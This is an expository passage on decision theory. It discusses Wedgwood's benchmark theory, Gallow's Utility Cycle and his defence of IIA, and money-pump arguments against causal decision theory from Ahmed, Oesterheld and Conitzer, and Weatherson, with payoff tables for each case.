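Wedgwood starts from Gandalf's remark in *The Lord of the Rings* that we have to decide only what to do with the time we are given. You can't affect whether you are a psychopath, so he thinks your decision should depend only on how your options compare within each state, not on how good or bad the state itself would be. He sets a benchmark for each state and scores an act by how far its value there is above or below the benchmark. With two options, the benchmark is the average of their values in that state. He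 then weights the scores by the probability of each state given the act, as EDT does.

In Egan's case, the benchmark is −45 if you are a psychopath and 5 if you aren't.

| Score relative to the benchmark | You are a psychopath | You are not a psychopath |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push | −45 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 45 | −5 |

Wedgwood treats pushing as proof that you are a psychopath and doing nothing as proof that you aren't. Pushing then scores −45 and doing nothing scores −5, so you should do nothing. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $500 above the benchmark in each state and taking one is $500 below it, so you should take both. With two options, Wedgwood's theory always favours an act that dominates the other. It also agrees with CDT whenever your choice gives no evidence about which state you are in.

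Together these results produce Ahmed's cycle. When all three options are available, Wedgwood excludes any option that another one dominates before he sets the benchmark. This removes B, and doing nothing beats A. So someone who follows his theory will press B if the only alternative is to do nothing, but adding A will make her give up this good bet and do nothing, even though she won't press A. Gallow retells an old joke about a man who prefers steak to chicken but switches to chicken when he hears that there is also fish.

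Wedgwood accepts that his theory violates IIA. He says that a choice between two options and a choice between three are different situations, and nobody can be in both at once. To decide what to do, you only need a ranking of the options you actually have. But he accepts that, within a single choice, you should rank two options the same way whether you consider them alone or with the rest. His theory satisfies this weaker principle because the benchmarks stay fixed within each choice.

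This shows that his follower doesn't contradict herself, but not that it's reasonable for extra options to influence her ranking. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, a blog post by Schwarz, adds a terrible option to Egan's case. The new option is worth −210 if you are a psychopath and −10 if you aren't, and choosing it is no evidence of whether you are one. If the benchmark is the average of all three options, it falls to −100 for psychopaths and 0 for everyone else. Pushing then scores 10 and doing nothing scores 0, so on this theory you should push.

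Wedgwood's exclusion rule is meant to deal with cases like this. You could always do something insane, such as giving all your money to the politician you most despise, and he thinks the mere availability of such acts shouldn't affect what it is rational to do. So he also excludes options you are virtually certain you will never choose. But this relies on the idea behind IIA, that some extra options are irrelevant, and he still has to say which ones.

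Schwarz doesn't think the exclusion rule works. You needn't be certain that you won't choose the terrible option, and it needn't be dominated, because you can add an extremely unlikely state in which it is the best of the three. He also gives an example in which the theory, without the rule, favours a dominated option. You can press a red button, a green button or neither, and you are confident that your duplicate in another room will make the same choice. Pressing neither pays $60 for certain and pressing green pays at most $55, but green gets the highest score. If the theory's own scores can favour a dominated act, it is hard to see what justifies excluding such acts in advance.

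Another of his objections uses only the two original options. Suppose a world without psychopaths is worth 100 to you instead of 10. Pushing still scores −45, but doing nothing now scores −50, so you should push. Yet pushing is still almost certain to kill you, which was why it seemed wrong. Wedgwood's theory recommends pushing whenever that world is worth more than 90, whereas Egan's own rule put the threshold at 1,710. This is a serious problem for Wedgwood's theory, which was designed to respect Egan's intuition.

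### A cycle without the button

Causalists who don't share Egan's intuition can also have circular preferences. Gallow shows this with a case he calls Utility Cycle, and notes that Ahmed discusses similar decisions in *Push the Button*. In Gallow's case, you must take one of three boxes, A, B or C. A predictor has already put $100 in one box and a bill for $100 in another, depending on which box she expected you to take.

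| | She expected A | She expected B | She expected C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

Whichever box you take, there is an 80% chance that she expected it and a 10% chance that she expected each of the others. Suppose you can't take C, although there is still a 10% chance that she wrongly expected you to. If she expected A or B, then B is better than A by $100. If she expected C, A is better by $200. So B is better by $70 on average (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200). This doesn't depend on how likely you think you are to take A, so B remains better however you deliberate. By the same reasoning, C is better than B when A is unavailable, and A is better than C when B is unavailable.

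Gallow assumes only that if one of two options would have the higher expected utility whichever you chose, you should choose it. Joyce, Arntzenius and Wedgwood all accept this. None of these three choices is unstable, unlike the choice between pushing and doing nothing.

These preferences can cost you money. Suppose you have asked an assistant to take box A. He offers to take B instead for $60, and tells you that C is no longer available. The predictor's forecast was about the box you would end up with, so B is still better than A by 70, and you should pay. He will make a similar offer if you start with B or C. Knowing this in advance doesn't help, because you will pay to exchange whichever box you choose. The boxes pay nothing on average, so you lose $60 on average.

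You could have had the same box for free by choosing it at the start and refusing to switch, so your sequence of choices is dominated. When one-boxers end up richer, causalists reply that two-boxers had worse options. Gallow admits that they can't give that reply here, because someone indifferent between the boxes would do better with the same money in front of them.

You might even pay to change the order in which you consider the boxes. If someone offers you A first, you know that if you refused it, you would then choose C over B. You prefer A to C, so you take A. If someone offers you B first, you know that you would end up with A if you refused, so you take B. You would therefore pay $60 to have B offered first, although you could have refused A and then taken B for nothing.

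### Gallow's defence

Gallow accepts all three preferences but wants to keep IIA. He argues that an extra option is relevant if it creates a cycle among your preferences. When only A and B are available, you have a reason to prefer B. When C is also available, you also have a reason to prefer A, because A is better than C and C is better than B. So C isn't irrelevant, and IIA doesn't apply.

He compares this to dinner at your boss's house. You might choose soda over beer if those are the only drinks, but choose beer if she also offers whiskey, because the whiskey changes what choosing soda or beer would suggest about you. In Utility Cycle, however, the only new consideration C adds is the cycle itself, since C doesn't change the payoffs of A and B or what you would learn from choosing either.

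Some causalists say instead that the change in credences makes it a different decision, as Schwarz did in reply to Ahmed. Gallow objects that your beliefs about what you will do also change as you deliberate. If such a change were enough to make it a different decision, you could get out of a decision just by thinking about it.

Gallow's defence doesn't fully rescue standard CDT. Suppose boxes F and F* each contain $50 if the predictor expected you to take either of them, and G contains $60 if she expected you to take G. Her predictions are 80% reliable. If you can choose only between F and G, and think you are equally likely to take either, F is worth $25 and G is worth $30. If F* is also available, and you think you are equally likely to take any of the three, F is worth $30 and G is worth $24. Adding F*, a duplicate of F, makes F better than G without creating a cycle, so standard CDT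 violates even Gallow's version of IIA. His own theory avoids this by making the ranking independent of how likely you think you are to choose each option.

Gallow doesn't deny that a causalist will lose the $60. He compares the loss to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person acts rationally but everyone ends up worse off. Here, the people are you at different times. If you can't bind your future self to refuse the exchange, a series of rational choices can leave you with a predictable loss. Someone who thinks rationality requires you to stick to a good plan will reject this defence, but Gallow says a causalist could adopt that view too and refuse to switch.

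He raised a similar version of the case in the comments on a blog post by Schwarz, *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. Schwarz replied that you should be undecided between the boxes, and that you shouldn't pay to switch if the predictor can't foresee how your indecision will end. But he conceded that you probably should pay if she can, and called the case "still worrying".

### What this means for Ahmed's argument

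The person who refuses to push can use Gallow's defence too. Adding B to a choice between A and doing nothing makes that person's preferences circular, so B isn't irrelevant, and Noonan can't assume that removing it makes no difference. But then IIA can't be used against anyone with circular preferences, who are the people Ahmed wants to criticize.

The abstract of *Push the Button* calls the violation of transitivity "untenable". If this means that your preferences in a series of two-way choices must never form a cycle, causalists' preferences in Utility Cycle violate the requirement. A causalist can't use the requirement to dismiss the intuition about the button and then ignore the requirement when choosing boxes. Ahmed can condemn every such cycle without undermining his own view, because EDT assigns each of the three boxes a value of 0 whatever else is available.

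A causalist could instead say that preferences have to be transitive only when they are based on the same credences. CDT's formula meets this requirement. B is better than A only if your credence that the predictor expected C is below a third, and the other two preferences require the same of your credences that it expected A and that it expected B. The three credences add up to 1, so they can't all be below a third, and you can't have all three preferences at once. Someone who has a credence of 0.05 throughout Ahmed's three choices and refuses to push does violate the requirement. But, as Schwarz pointed out, a person who can tell which way she is leaning won't have the same credence in all three choices.

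### Arguments that CDT loses money

Ahmed's 2014 book argues against CDT using sequences of choices, which *Push the Button* does not do. Weirich describes two of the book's cases. In Newcomb-Insurance, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 only if the predictor expected you to take only the opaque box. After choosing, but before looking inside, you bet on whether she was right. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

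| | She expected one box | She expected two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A causalist may take both boxes and then bet that the predictor was right, which pays $25. Taking one box and betting that she was wrong would have paid $75, whatever she predicted. According to Ahmed, causalists defend two-boxing on the principle that it is irrational to choose an option when you know that a particular alternative would leave you better off. He argues that this principle should also apply to sequences of choices.

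In Psycho-Insurance, pressing a button loses you $1 if the predictor expected you to press it and wins you $1 if she didn't. Her predictions are at least 75% reliable. You can then bet that she was right, which wins you $0.50 if she was and loses you $1.50 if she wasn't. If you are a causalist and expect to take the bet, you won't press the button. But you would have been $0.50 better off pressing it and refusing the bet, whatever she predicted.

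Evidentialists would do no better by this standard. If the predictor is more than 75% reliable, they would also leave the button alone and take the bet. In Newcomb-Insurance, with a sufficiently reliable predictor, they would take one box and bet that she was right, which is $50 worse in both states than taking two boxes and betting that she was wrong. Ahmed objects that causalists rely on dominance in Newcomb's problem but can't always respect it over a sequence. Weirich replies that you control each choice directly but the sequence only indirectly, so a sequence is rational if each choice in it is, even if another sequence dominates it.

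Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, give an example that needs only one choice. A seller offers you two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted you wouldn't buy. Her predictions are 75% reliable, so the box you buy has only a 25% chance of containing the money, and you lose $0.25 on average. But she can't have predicted that you would buy both boxes, so at least one contains $3. You must therefore think at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain the money, which makes it worth at least $0.50 more than its price by CDT's formula.

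More deliberation doesn't help, because even if you become equally inclined to buy either box, both still seem worth buying. This makes the case harder for causalists than the psychopath button, where deliberation at least removed the advantage of pushing.

A causalist might object that the average loss of $0.25 assumes EDT's way of calculating expected losses. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier choice. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. You know you would otherwise buy a box, and you expect that purchase to lose you $0.25, so you pay. You have lost $0.20 for certain, when you could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

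Gallow's defence would cover this version, since on Monday you can't bind yourself to refuse on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this change of mind is harder to excuse than others that causalists accept. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends committing to one box before the predictor examines you, but taking both afterwards, because you can no longer affect the prediction. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday to explain the change of mind.

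They also consider changes to CDT. If you could follow on Tuesday whatever plan you would have committed to on Monday, you would avoid the certain loss, but this doesn't help in the version with a single choice. A more promising approach is to consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the one that makes it look worst. You would then buy neither box but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

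Losing money in one example doesn't show that a theory is worse overall. Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) describes a game in which EDT does worse than some causal theories. You see the result of a coin toss and then say "Up" or "Down". A demon who has predicted your strategy hears what you say and guesses how the coin landed. If it landed heads, you should obviously say "Up". If it landed tails, your average payoffs are as follows.

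| The coin landed tails | Demon expected "Up" on tails | Demon expected "Down" on tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| Say "Down" | 22 | 44 |

The demon is almost always right, so under EDT you compare 34 with 44 and say "Down". But your answer then reveals how the coin landed, and you average 42 over the whole game. Under Gallow's and Wedgwood's theories, you compare the advantage of 12 for "Up" in the first column with the advantage of 4 for "Down" in the second, and say "Up". If you always say "Up", you reveal nothing, so the demon has to guess. She sometimes guesses tails when the coin landed heads, which pays you 400 and raises your average to 127.

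Weatherson's target is the argument that two-boxing must be wrong because one-boxers end up richer. He thinks evidentialists can't rely on it when the same reasoning would count against them in his game. He says that his game is not an argument against EDT. If the prize of 400 were less than 60, EDT would do better on average, although neither theory's advice would change. He also says that Arntzenius's and Gustafsson's theories favour "Down" after tails, so not every causalist would win the larger amount.

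Ian Wells had already described a two-stage case in which evidentialists do worse than causalists. Ahmed replied that the comparison was unfair because the two groups start with different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson answers that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs about what is in the opaque box. He adds that Ahmed's reply doesn't apply to Weatherson's own game, where everyone has the same beliefs after the coin lands tails.

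The problem of inconsistent choices over time may not be specific to CDT or EDT. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that every theory that satisfies two attractive principles faces a similar problem, under the assumptions about belief that make the charges of inconsistency succeed against CDT and EDT.
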